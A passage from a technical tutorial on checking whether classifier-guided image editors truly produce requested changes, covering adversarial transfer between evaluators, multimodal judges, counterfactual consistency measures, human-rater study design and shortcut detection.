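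They then added X-rays with edited views to the training data. Under the strongest correlation, this lowered the share of changed diagnoses from 59.3% to 11.5%. If one generator had produced both the training and the test edits, a classifier could have passed the audit by learning that generator's quirks. According to their appendix, Xing and colleagues therefore used one version of RadCF for the training images and another for the audit, although their main text names the same version for both. The two versions start from the same pretrained generator and may share some of its quirks, so an audit with an unrelated generator would be stricter.

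## When the separate evaluator is wrong too

A separate evaluator exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't also work on it. In the pixel-sum example, the guiding predictor accepted a face with only a tenth of a smile after one gradient step, but a second classifier with unrelated pixel signs gave that face a probability of just 0.17.

Suppose instead that the second classifier has the same signs as the first on half the pixels and unrelated signs on the rest. The matching half of the pattern adds 1.8 to its logit and the slight smile adds 0.4. The logit rises from −2 to about 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, this evaluator accepts a face that isn't smiling.

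The two classifiers now agree on about 75% of the signs, since unrelated signs agree half the time. Agreement on 72% would have been enough to reach the threshold. A second gradient step of the same size would double the pattern and lower the required agreement to 58%, while keeping each pixel within about three brightness levels of the original. Strong guidance can therefore make the separate evaluator wrong even when the two networks overlap only slightly.

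### Why networks share invisible patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the overlap comes from the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst change $\delta$ that a fixed limit $\Delta$ allows:

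$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful on ordinary photographs but not under such changes.

The signed pixel sum can be a feature of this kind. Suppose each pixel varies independently between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1. In smiling photographs, each pixel's average is shifted from the overall mean by 0.0003 in the direction of its sign, and in unsmiling ones by the same amount in the opposite direction. These shifts are too small to see, but over 10,000 pixels they add up to 3 in either direction, against a standard deviation of 10. A classifier that used only the sum would be right 62% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives the sum the weight of 0.06 that the example assumed. The scaled feature has a usefulness of 0.29. An adversary who can move each pixel by 0.006 can shift the sum by 60, which lowers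 its usefulness to −5.5.

On this account, any network trained on these photographs can lower its loss by using the sum. Training the evaluator on new photographs from the same source doesn't remove the problem. If networks learned each pixel's sign from the average difference between smiling and unsmiling photographs, two networks trained on separate sets of about 120,000 photographs would agree on about 75% of the signs. They would agree on more if the sets were larger, so an evaluator with more training data could be easier to mislead.

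Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real adversarial patterns contain such evidence. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and chose a target class for each photograph. They then added a faint pattern that made a standard classifier output the target class, and relabelled the photograph to match. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, since a picture of a dog, for example, might now be labelled "cat".

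They trained new classifiers on this set and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. With randomly chosen targets, accuracy was 63.3%, far above the 10% expected by chance but below the 95.3% from ordinary training. A small amount of visible evidence can leak into this version of the data. In a stricter version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would have lowered test accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the faint patterns must carry information that holds on real photographs.

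Ilyas and colleagues connected this with transfer by training five architectures on patterns made for a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those patterns, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result fits the theory. They also cite an experiment by Nakkiran that fits it, in which training on perturbations designed not to transfer did not produce a good classifier. The same experiment shows that some adversarial examples exploit no shared feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which extends the theory, still describes the field's understanding of transfer as incomplete.

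Visible shortcuts can transfer too. *NatADiff* notes that classifiers trained on independent datasets can learn the same cue, such as the ocean around a shark, because the cue accompanies the label in every dataset. Likewise, training an evaluator on X-rays from a new hospital would not stop it from associating pacemakers with heart disease.

### Evaluators that accepted the wrong person

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, examined generated faces that had been optimised until one classifier identified them as a particular person. Privacy researchers have long used separate evaluators to judge such images. In the standard test, the evaluator is trained on the same photographs as the classifier to recognise the same people, and an image counts as a success if the evaluator identifies it as the intended person.

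Ho and colleagues picked out the images that did not show the right person and counted how many the evaluator accepted anyway. As a control, they took an equal number of photographs of strangers and gave each a random name from the evaluator's list.

| Guiding predictor | Evaluator | Accepted: generated images of the wrong person | Accepted: photographs of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
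| ResNet-18 | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| VGG-16 | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

These evaluators accepted most of the failed images that had been optimised against another network, although error rates measured on photographs would have suggested that they almost never accept the wrong person. MaxViT accepted almost three quarters of these images, despite being a transformer with a design quite unlike ResNet-18's.

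Ho and colleagues conclude that many of the failures contain Type I adversarial features. A Type I adversarial example is an image that looks clearly different from the original to a person but keeps the classifier's original label. The adversarial changes discussed so far do the reverse, changing the label while the image looks the same. Ho and colleagues point out that a wrongly accepted face fits the Type I definition. However, any wrongly accepted face would fit it, whatever misled the classifier. The evidence for their conclusion is the gap between the last two columns.

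That gap could also arise if the evaluator responds to partial resemblance, since a failed image may have the right hair, skin tone and face shape without being recognisable as the person. The control can't separate the two explanations, because a randomly chosen stranger usually doesn't resemble the person at all. Photographs of look-alikes would make a stricter control. The control rates are also low partly because the evaluator for the first two rows chooses among 530 people, so a random guess would be right only 0.2% of the time. An evaluator with two answers, "smiling" and "not smiling", would have a much higher chance rate.

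Transfer was far weaker in the experiment by Väth and colleagues. Their committee accepted at most 28% of the images guided by ordinary classifiers, although all the networks had trained on ImageNet. Their edits started from a photograph of the wrong class and stayed close to it, whereas the face generator had no original to stay close to and could move much further towards whatever raised the score. Shared training data therefore makes transfer possible but doesn't determine how strong it will be.

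### A multimodal model as judge

Ho and colleagues propose an evaluator with a different training history, a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images). They show Gemini 2.0 Flash a generated face alongside four real photographs of the person and ask whether all five images show the same person. They instruct it to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no.

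On real photographs from the FaceScrub face dataset, the judge accepted 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching ones. To test it on generated faces, Ho and colleagues had four people label each of 300 images and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The judge accepted 95.2% of the images that people had matched to the person and 22.9% of those they had not. Its false-acceptance rate was thus about five times as high on generated faces as on real ones, even with the most disputed images excluded. In another comparison with human labels, the false-acceptance rate was 15.1% for the judge and 43.7% for the standard evaluators.

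Ho and colleagues then used the judge to reassess 27 set-ups, and in all of them the standard evaluator accepted more images than the judge did. Four of the set-ups used a guiding predictor that had been altered to make it harder to exploit. The table shows six of the 27, and its last two columns treat the judge's verdict as correct.

| Guiding predictor and subject | Judge accepts | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator accepts, of those the judge accepts | Evaluator accepts, of those the judge rejects |
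|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, faces | 28.4% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| VGG-16, faces | 73.7% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | 74.6% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-101, faces | 28.7% | 84.7% | 89.6% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-101 with early layers frozen, faces | 25.1% | 34.2% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-101 with some skip connections removed, faces | 19.5% | 43.5% | 54.9% | 40.7% |

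Across the 27 set-ups, the rate in the last column ranges from 15% to 99%. The difference between the last two columns matters even more, because it corresponds to $a-b$, the divisor in the formula for the share $g$ of successful edits. In 21 of the 23 set-ups without an altered predictor, this difference is below 9 percentage points. In four of them it is negative, so the evaluator accepted failures slightly more often than successes. With a difference this small, the evaluator provides almost no information about which images worked, and dividing by it would make $g$ meaningless.

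The judge's mistakes exaggerate this result. When it counts failed images as successes, the two groups become more alike and the columns move closer together. If the judge's error rates on the 215 labelled images applied to the ResNet-18 set-up, the formula would reduce the 28.4% success rate to 7.6%, and about three quarters of the images the judge accepted would be failures. But those error rates can't apply to every set-up. With the face generator trained on artworks, the judge accepted only 1.6% of all images, which is impossible if it wrongly accepts 22.9% of failures. Anyone using such a judge therefore has to measure its errors on the generator being tested.

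The standard evaluators' true error rate is also unclear. It is 43.7% when measured against human labels, but higher than that in 22 of the 23 set-ups without an altered predictor when measured against the judge. The difference may come from the mix of set-ups in the labelled sample or from the removal of images on which people disagreed. By either measure, evaluators that accept around 1% of strangers accept a large share of failed generated images.

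The two altered versions of ResNet-101 show how misleading this can be. Freezing the early layers lowered the evaluator's acceptance rate by 50 points but the judge's by less than 4. By the judge's figures, the quality of the generated images had barely changed, and the evaluator's rate fell mainly because the images no longer misled it. Ho and colleagues suggest that freezing preserved features from earlier training on other images, while every layer of the evaluator had adapted to the face photographs, so the two networks had less in common. The evaluator also ranked the two alterations in the opposite order from the judge.

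The judge has practical weaknesses as well. The measured success rate had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across three wordings of the question. Ho and colleagues highlight a case in which the judge reverses the evaluator's ranking of two guiding predictors, but the judge's results for the two differ by only 1.8 points, which a change of wording could produce. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer for more than three quarters of the pairs. After Ho and colleagues removed the identity-related wording, it refused at most 2%. Changing the judge from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 moved the success rate by only 0.7 points, but two versions of one model family are not independent checks.

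The experiments do not establish why the judge does better. Its training data differs from the evaluators', but it is also given reference photographs and can answer "no", while the evaluators must assign a name to every face. A judge that recognises people well may still miss other faults. For example, the multimodal reward model that Hong and colleagues tested usually failed to tell damaged images from undamaged ones.

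### What happens to the 620 accepted smiles

The earlier estimate of 640 real smiles among 1,000 edits assumed that the evaluator accepts only 5% of failed edits. If it accepts 40%, a little below the 43.7% that Ho and colleagues measured against human labels, the share of successful edits falls from 0.64 to 0.41:

$$g=\frac{0.62-0.40}{0.94-0.40}=0.41$$

The same 620 acceptances now imply about 410 real smiles. The smaller divisor raises the standard error of $g$ from 1.7 to 2.8 points, but uncertainty about the 40% acceptance rate for failed edits matters much more. If the evaluator accepted 62% of failed edits, $g$ would be zero. Depending on that rate, the 620 acceptances could imply anywhere from 0 to 640 real smiles.

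Somebody has to look at actual edits, because photographs of unsmiling people can't settle the question. Suppose the evaluator accepted 62% of the edits, and a person finds real smiles in 62 of 100 accepted edits and 6 of 100 rejected ones. The estimated share of all edits with real smiles is then $0.62\times0.62+0.38\times0.06=0.41$, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 47%. Checking 200 random edits without any evaluator would give an only slightly wider interval, so this evaluator saves little work.

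### What a score for single images cannot show

Even a perfect evaluator would miss a loss of variety if it judged one image at a time. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that a generator's average reward is linear in the distribution of its images. That average is highest when the generator produces only the top-scoring image. The same is true of the average score from an evaluator not used in training, so that score can keep rising while the images become more alike.

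Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, and compared the usual KL penalty with added terms that act directly on the distribution of finished images. At the same reward, the added terms increased diversity by up to 29%, so two generators can have the same score but differ considerably in variety. For the prompt "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant", the version with the extra term produced a wider range of scenes.

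Their diversity measure uses DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. It turns each image into a vector $z(x)$ of length 1, and the measure is the average cosine distance between two independently generated images:

$$\mathrm{Div}=\mathbb E\big[1-z(x)^\top z(x')\big]=1-\big\|\mathbb E[z(x)]\big\|^2$$

If a generator produces two pictures equally often and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, diversity is 0.2. If the generator stops producing the lower-scoring picture, diversity falls to 0 and the average score goes up.

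For a photo editor, the comparison should use repeated edits of the same photograph. If an editor gave 1,000 people the same broad grin, its outputs would still look diverse because the people differ.

### Disagreement that is not a shortcut

An evaluator can also raise a false alarm. The clearest case comes from molecule design, where a generator proposes molecules and a predictor scores how likely each is to act on a biological target. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) used three random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. One guided the generator and the other two served as controls. They trained one control on the same molecules as the guiding forest but with a different random seed, and the other on a separate half of the data. As the generator raised the guiding score, the control scores lagged far behind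 and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generator was exploiting quirks of the guiding forest or its data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, checked whether the forests agreed on molecules that no generator had optimised. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training and added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates. Among the molecules with the highest guiding scores, the guiding forest and the forest trained on the other half of the data already differed by about 0.3 on average. For the target EGFR, the top guiding scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the corresponding control scores were below 0.2. A generator would therefore have produced a gap between the two scores just by finding ordinary molecules with high guiding scores, without exploiting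 the guiding forest.

Selecting the top-scoring molecules explains much of such a gap. A molecule can rank at the top for one forest because it is active or because that forest's score for it is too high, and another forest will probably not have the same error. Errors were likely because the datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active.

Langevin and colleagues turned this into a test. For each generated molecule, they sampled control scores from held-out molecules with similar guiding scores. This gave a range in which 95% of control scores should fall if the generator added no disagreement between the two scores beyond what the held-out molecules already showed. The generated molecules' control scores did not fall below this range.

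Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out exploitation. With so few molecules, the range may be too wide to reveal a moderate effect. The method also needs held-out examples that score as high as the generated ones, and on EGFR the highest held-out score was about 0.6.

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the forests agreed from the start, one by dividing pairs of similar molecules between the training halves and the other by making the forests less prone to fit noise. The gap almost disappeared, but they had also changed the molecules from which the generators started, so better agreement may not be the only reason. Some of the generated molecules were still useless to a chemist, with features such as long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, even though all three forests gave similar scores.

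The same check works for the smile editor, where the guiding predictor accepted 970 edits and the evaluator 620. The comparison should use real photographs with the same guiding scores as the edits:

| Guiding score | Edits | Evaluator accepts, of real photographs with this score | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 700 | 90% | 630 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 270 | 60% | 162 |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
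| Total | 1,000 | | 795 |

With these invented rates, ordinary disagreement accounts for 175 of the 350 missing acceptances. The other 175 need a different explanation, such as a shortcut or blurring by the editor.

### Making an evaluator more independent

No evaluator is completely independent of the guiding predictor, since both have to learn what a smile looks like. The evidence suggests several ways to reduce the overlap between them and measure what remains.

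- Use training photographs from a different source before changing the architecture. A new architecture trained on the same photographs can still learn the same invisible patterns, as MaxViT's results suggest.
- Avoid building the guiding predictor and the evaluator from the same pretrained network, which would give them many features in common from the start.
- Change the task as well. A network that locates the corners of the mouth, or one that compares the edit with reference photographs, has less in common with a smile classifier than another smile classifier does. Where possible, let the evaluator answer "neither".
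- If the guiding predictor is an ordinary classifier, include an adversarially robust classifier among the evaluators. Its training discourages the use of non-robust features, though it may miss more real smiles.
- Measure transfer directly. Take photographs of unsmiling people, add the faint pattern that most raises the guiding predictor's score, and count how many the evaluator accepts. None of them contains a smile, so any rise above the usual 5% is due to transfer. The test covers only invisible patterns.
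- Fix a multimodal judge's prompt before looking at the results, repeat the evaluation with other wordings, and report refusals separately.
- Have people label a sample of edits from each new version of the system. Any change to the guiding predictor can alter how often the evaluator accepts failures, so an error rate measured on the old version may no longer apply.

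## Other checks: consistency, known ground truth, human raters and probing the guide

Any smile classifier may rely on the same shortcut as the guiding predictor. Instead of using a second smile classifier, other checks compare the editor's images with each other, measure an attribute with a fixed formula, collect people's judgements, or test the guiding predictor itself.

### Three properties of a sound edit

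Monteiro and colleagues treat an editor as a function $f(x,a,a^*)$ that takes a photograph $x$, its recorded attributes $a$ and the requested attributes $a^*$, and returns the edited image. They build on proofs that three properties hold for counterfactuals in every causal model and that no further property is needed. Anyone who can run the editor can test all three without knowing how it works.

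Composition means that asking for the attributes an image already has changes nothing, so $f(x,a,a)=x$. To test it, run this null edit $m$ times in a row and measure the distance $d$ from the original, such as the average absolute difference between pixels. (The hat marks the actual editor, as opposed to an ideal one.)

$$\text{composition}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\ \hat f^{(m)}(x,a,a)\big)$$

Reversibility means that an edit followed by its opposite restores the original. With $\hat p(x,a,a^*)=\hat f\big(\hat f(x,a,a^*),a^*,a\big)$ for one round trip, the measure is

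$$\text{reversibility}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\ \hat p^{(m)}(x,a,a^*)\big)$$

Effectiveness means that the edited image has the requested value. For attribute $k$, an edit $\hat f_k$ changes that attribute alone, and a function $\widehat{Pa}_k$ reads its value from the result:

$$\text{effectiveness}_k=d_k\big(\widehat{Pa}_k(\hat f_k(x,a_k,a_k^*)),\ a_k^*\big)$$

The reading function is usually a separate evaluator, which Monteiro and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, so the effectiveness check has all of its weaknesses. The composition and reversibility checks don't need a classifier.

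A null edit can expose amplification. If a patient has a mild effusion and the request is "effusion", an editor trained with hard labels may make the effusion more severe. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, describe a similar case in which a face halfway to a smile was labelled "not smiling". Their model's reconstruction followed the label and removed the half-smile. Borderline images make the best test cases, because when the guiding predictor already gives the recorded label a high probability, its gradient is close to zero and the null edit hardly tests the guidance.

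A round trip detects changes that the return edit doesn't undo. If adding a smile makes the sixty-year-old woman look thirty and removing it leaves her looking thirty, the error is large. But an editor that follows a correlation between smiling and youth can pass, because removing the smile makes her look older again. Amplification shifts the image the same way whether the smile is added or removed, so its effect should grow over repeated trips.

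Even an ideal editor can't reverse some changes. Removing glasses from an image also removes the information about their shape, so an editor that puts glasses back can't reliably restore the original pair. Monteiro and colleagues warn that for most real data nobody knows whether the true process is reversible. A high reversibility error is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a high composition error.

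### Perfect scores for doing nothing

Wu and colleagues object that a model which always returns its input unchanged is useless but gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Monteiro and colleagues had included this model as a control in an experiment on coloured handwritten digits. Its composition and reversibility errors were both 0.00, but when a different digit was requested, the evaluator detected that digit only 10.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A second control did not use the input image and generated a new one with the requested attributes. It scored 97.1% on the digit, but its composition and reversibility errors were both 19.04.

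An ordinary autoencoder fell between them, with 98.7% accuracy, a composition error of 5.98 and a reversibility error of 7.67. After ten null edits, its composition error had risen to 17.36, close to that of the model that never saw the input. Testing only one null edit would not have shown how quickly the autoencoder was losing the original image.

The unchanged image fails the third axiom, so the objection doesn't refute the axioms. It does show that two good scores can't compensate for a bad one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the measures show one model is better than another only if it scores better on all three.

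Even that rule fails if the evaluator is wrong. Suppose an editor only adds the faint pixel pattern from the smile example, which changes each pixel by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. A null edit leaves the photograph almost unchanged, and a round trip changes each pixel by at most about 0.012. If the evaluator also classifies the pattern as a smile, this editor gets excellent scores on all three measures without ever producing one.

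### What a higher guidance scale costs

In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) used the three measures to re-examine DiffSCM, a diffusion editor steered by a separately trained classifier. They tested it on turning handwritten digits into other digits. The original version had the smallest reversibility error of the models they compared and the second-smallest composition error, mainly because it rarely changed the digit. They then trained its diffusion model for longer and raised the guidance scale. The errors below are in hundredths of the brightness range.

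| DiffSCM version | Digit accuracy | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 17.02% | 0.410 | 1.31 |
| Re-run, scale 10 | 73.83% | 0.605 | 3.92 |
| Re-run, scale 20 | 96.00% | 0.945 | 3.94 |
| Re-run, scale 30 | 98.73% | 1.22 | 4.42 |

Only the last three rows isolate the effect of the guidance scale, because the re-run used 500,000 training steps and the original used 30,000. Raising the scale from 10 to 20 increased accuracy by 22 points and the composition error by 56%, but barely changed the reversibility error. Raising it from 20 to 30 added less than 3 points of accuracy, while the composition error rose by another 29% and the reversibility error by 12%. These increments matter when choosing a scale, because most of the accuracy gain comes before most of the increase in reversibility error.

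The original setting also shows that a tuning measure can mislead. Its developers chose the scale using their own divergence measure, and Rasal and colleagues blame that choice for much of the poor effectiveness.

Rasal and colleagues also tested their own editor, which uses classifier-free guidance. At a guidance strength of 1.5, one version reached 99.63% accuracy with a composition error of 0.615 and a reversibility error of 2.56. It beat DiffSCM at scale 30 on all three measures, which is the kind of clear win Wu and colleagues require. The type of guidance may not be the only cause, because the two editors also encode the original image differently.

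The same trade-off appears in editors without guidance. Monteiro and colleagues tested an autoencoder with 42 levels of hidden code on celebrity portraits. When it kept all of the original face's codes, its composition error was 3.66 and its F1 score for smiling, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.848. When it kept only 8, the F1 score rose to 0.933, but the composition error rose to 20.89.

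### Attributes that a formula can measure

Some attributes don't need a classifier. Morpho-MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Rasal and colleagues used, comes with a library of functions that set and measure the thickness, slant and brightness of a stroke. Because a program made the images, the experimenter also knows what causes what. In their version, brightness depends on thickness $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

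$$\text{brightness}=191\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2t-5+0.5\epsilon)}}$$

A digit with $t=2.5$ and $\epsilon=0$ has a brightness of 95.5. If a user sets the thickness to 3.5, the correct brightness is 168, because thickness causes brightness. If the request is a partial intervention that holds brightness fixed, the correct brightness is still 95.5. A function can check either answer, so the editor can't pass by adding an invisible pattern that changes a classifier's output.

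Guidance looks less effective when thickness is measured directly than when a classifier judges it. The table shows results for thickness edits with one version of Rasal and colleagues' editor. The edits should not have changed the digit, and a classifier checked whether they did.

| Guidance strength | Measured thickness error | Digit accuracy (classifier) | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
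| None | 2.99% | 96.55% | 1.34 |
| 1.5 | 1.96% | 99.61% | 2.35 |
| 3 | 1.95% | 99.89% | 4.78 |
| 4.5 | 1.98% | 99.98% | 5.70 |

The first step improved the thickness, but stronger guidance improved it no further and increased the reversibility error. Digit accuracy kept rising, past the roughly 99.5% that the classifier scores on its own test. This may be slight amplification, where edited digits become clearer examples of their class than real ones. Someone who looked only at the classifier's accuracy would have chosen the strongest guidance.

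An edited image can have the right value for one attribute and still be wrong in other ways. Since the library can make the requested change to the original digit, Wu and colleagues could compute the true counterfactual image and compare every pixel. After thickness edits, a simplified version of their model and an autoencoder by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had similar average thickness errors, 0.32 and 0.31. But the autoencoder preserved much less of the digit, with a mean squared pixel error of 0.0220 against 0.0067 for the simplified model.

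The same experiments showed a generator exploiting its guide. Wu and colleagues' simplified model learned partly from a discriminator, a network that distinguishes real image-label pairs from generated ones. When the requested brightness was far from the original, the generator eventually produced nonsensical images. Wu and colleagues explain that the discriminator's training had included no comparable images, so it couldn't recognise these as fake. Their full model, which adds a penalty when the original and edited images lead to different hidden codes, didn't have this problem.

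### From digits to photographs

With digits, the causal graph is known and a program can check the answer, so a method that fails on them has a problem worth fixing before anyone tries it on faces. Success on digits is much weaker evidence of how the method will perform on faces.

Small images leave less room for invisible patterns. A Morpho-MNIST digit has 784 pixels. In the small smile classifier, that many pixels with the same weights would supply 41% of the gain from a gradient step, compared with 90% for 10,000 pixels. Digits also lack most of what an editor must preserve in a photograph, such as lighting, background and skin. Monteiro and colleagues used another synthetic collection in which six attributes determine the whole image, so an editor given those attributes as labels can do perfectly while ignoring the input image.

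A model that does best on one dataset can do badly on another. Wu and colleagues' full model had the lowest pixel errors of all the models in their digit experiments. But when Rasal and colleagues trained it on celebrity portraits, its F1 score was 3.4 out of 100 for glasses after edits to glasses, and 33.8 for smiling after edits to smiles. It scored above 97 on the attribute that should have stayed the same, so it seems to have left most faces nearly unchanged. Rasal and colleagues hadn't cropped the photographs as the model's developers do, and they accept that more tuning might help.

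The trade-off between guidance and preservation did carry over from the synthetic data. For glasses edits on the same portraits, Rasal and colleagues' editor had an F1 score of 94.1 without guidance, 99.1 at strength 2 and 99.3 at strength 3. The composition error rose from 0.034 to 0.130 and then 0.196. Synthetic data is therefore more useful for learning how a setting affects results than for predicting which method will perform best.

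A developer can also create a known answer in real photographs by stamping a small grey square on some of them. The developer then asks the editor to remove the square and compares the result with the untouched photograph. The background is as complex as in real use, but the square is still a much simpler attribute than a smile.

### Asking people

Wu and colleagues note that faces are popular for testing edits because people can judge them without special knowledge. Surveys of overall preference, such as the one by Kawar and colleagues, can show which images people like better. Detecting shortcuts requires asking raters separately whether an image is realistic and whether it shows the requested change. If the request was for a smile, a realistic picture of an unsmiling woman should get full marks on the first question and none on the second.

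A human-rater test of the smile editor uses a random sample of finished edits, not filtered by the guiding predictor's score. It also includes real smiling photographs, real unsmiling ones and photographs that went through the editor with the guidance switched off. All the images have the same size and compression, so that raters can't spot the edited ones from the file format. The edits include requests to remove a smile as well as to add one, because otherwise "smiling" is always the safe guess.

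One group of raters sees single images and answers "Is this person smiling?" with yes, no or can't tell. A different group answers "Does this look like an ordinary photograph?", so that damaged skin doesn't influence the answer about the smile. A third group sees the original and the edit side by side, in random order, and judges whether they show the same person and whether one looks older. This group also sees pairs made with the unguided editor, to measure how often people report a difference that guidance didn't cause.

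Raters shouldn't know the request, the method or the guiding predictor's score, and none should see two versions of the same face except in the paired task. Researchers should set the rules for excluding careless raters before looking at any results. Three people should judge each image. Researchers should report how often the raters disagree and keep the disputed images, because an ambiguous expression such as a half-smile is also a result.

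The number of images depends on the precision required. To estimate a share $p$ to within $\pm d$ with 95% confidence, the sample needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

images. The worst case is $p=0.5$, which gives 385 images for a margin of 5 points. People make mistakes too, and the correction for evaluator errors applies to them. If raters accept 97% of the real smiles and 4% of the unsmiling faces, dividing by 0.93 widens the margin, and restoring it takes 445 images. With only 150 control photographs of each kind, uncertainty about those two rates widens the margin again, to about 5.5 points. Three ratings of one image don't count as three images, and several edits of one person count for less than edits of different people.

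Comparing two guidance scales takes fewer photographs if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose their true success rates are 60% and 70%. If each scale is tested on different photographs, it takes about 354 edits per scale to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both are tested on the same photographs, about 155 photographs are enough, assuming that only the better scale succeeds in 15% of cases and only the worse one succeeds in 5%.

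Human raters will correctly reject a face whose only change is an invisible pattern, but they won't notice such a pattern if the face also has a real smile. This matters if the images will later be used to train or test another classifier. Rating X-rays requires radiologists, and even they may be unable to check attributes, such as race, that a network can predict from the image.

### Flipping one cue

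All these checks are applied to the generated images. One can test whether the guiding predictor itself relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue in ordinary photographs and checking whether the predictor's output changes. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* presents a pipeline for this, built around an editor called FastDiME.

FastDiME steers a diffusion model with a classifier that detects the cue, such as a pacemaker. This classifier must be a different network from the one under test. From halfway through the guided denoising, FastDiME compares its estimate of the finished image with the original, marks the regions that differ most, and restores the original everywhere else. This helps keep the heart unchanged while the pacemaker is removed. Editing 1,000 portraits took 46 minutes, compared with over 12 hours for DiME, the editor it builds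 on.

To validate the pipeline, Weng, Pegios and colleagues trained classifiers whose dependence on the cue they could control. For each task, they made three training sets, in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the images with the target label also had the cue. At 50%, the cue carries no information about the label. They then flipped the cue in every image of a balanced test set and recorded how each classifier's confidence changed.

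The table covers four tasks. The mean absolute change ignores direction. The directional effect, calculated here from the reported figures, is half the difference between the average fall in confidence when the cue disappears and the average fall when it appears. The subtraction cancels any shift that editing causes in both cases. Both measures are in percentage points.

| Collection | Label | Cue | Absolute change at 50 / 75 / 100% | Directional effect at 50 / 75 / 100% |
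|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 12 / 15 / 36 | 0.5 / 8.5 / 33 |
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 3 / 7 / 13 | 0.5 / 5.5 / 13 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Malignant | Ruler marks | 9 / 10 / 19 | −0.5 / 5 / 17.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | Age | Smile | 14 / 17 / 32 | 2.5 / 11 / 31.5 |

The absolute change and the directional effect both rise with the correlation in the training data. However, even classifiers trained on balanced data have an absolute change of up to 14 points, so this measure alone doesn't prove dependence. Their directional effect is close to zero, which makes the directional effect easier to interpret.

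Ordinary accuracy tests can also hint at a shortcut. The CheXpert classifier trained at 100% correlation had an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same correlation and 0.58 on balanced ones. But if pacemakers usually appear together with text labels on the scan, that drop can't show which of the two the classifier used. Adding or removing only the pacemaker can show whether the classifier relied on it.

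The test is reliable only if the edit fully changes the cue and leaves the disease unchanged. If an edit changes the cue classifier's output but leaves the pacemaker visible, the classifier under test will seem less dependent on the pacemaker than it is. This may have happened with the chest drains, where adding one raised the most biased classifier's confidence by 22 points but removing one lowered it by only 4. If the edit also changes the disease, the classifier will seem too dependent on the cue. Weng and colleagues reduced that risk by training the cue classifier for medical images only on patients with the disease, but some of their edits still changed more than the cue. The method also can't find a cue that nobody suspects.

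### Is the guide faulty, or is the generator exploiting it?

If smile edits often return a younger, unsmiling face with a smile score of 0.97, the smile predictor may be relying on age. To test this, researchers can make ordinary faces younger and older with an age editor that doesn't use the predictor, and compare the smile scores. They can judge how strong the effect is by running the same test on copies of the predictor trained on photographs in which 50%, 75% and 100% of the smiling faces are young.

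A directional effect of 30 points would show that the predictor has learned to use age, but age alone wouldn't explain the whole failure, since a shift of 30 points can't raise a score from 0.12 to 0.97. An effect near zero would show that the predictor doesn't have this bias, and would suggest that the generator is exploiting the predictor or that some other cue is responsible.

The failed edits can help narrow this down. One test is to run them through the age editor twice, once with its guidance off and once with a request for the original age. The noise in the unguided run should destroy most faint patterns without changing the apparent age. If the smile score drops sharply in that run, and real smiling photographs keep their scores under the same treatment, an invisible pattern was responsible. If the score stays high in the unguided run but falls once the woman looks sixty again, the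 predictor was responding to her age. If it stays high in both, the next step is to look for a different visible change.

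## Guiding with an adversarially robust classifier

If tests on failed edits suggest that an invisible pattern is responsible, an obvious repair is to guide with a predictor whose output barely changes in response to such patterns. An adversarially robust classifier should have this property because it is trained on images with perturbations designed to fool it. Its gradients also tend to look like the requested object. There is less evidence that using one improves the finished images.

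### Training on the worst small change

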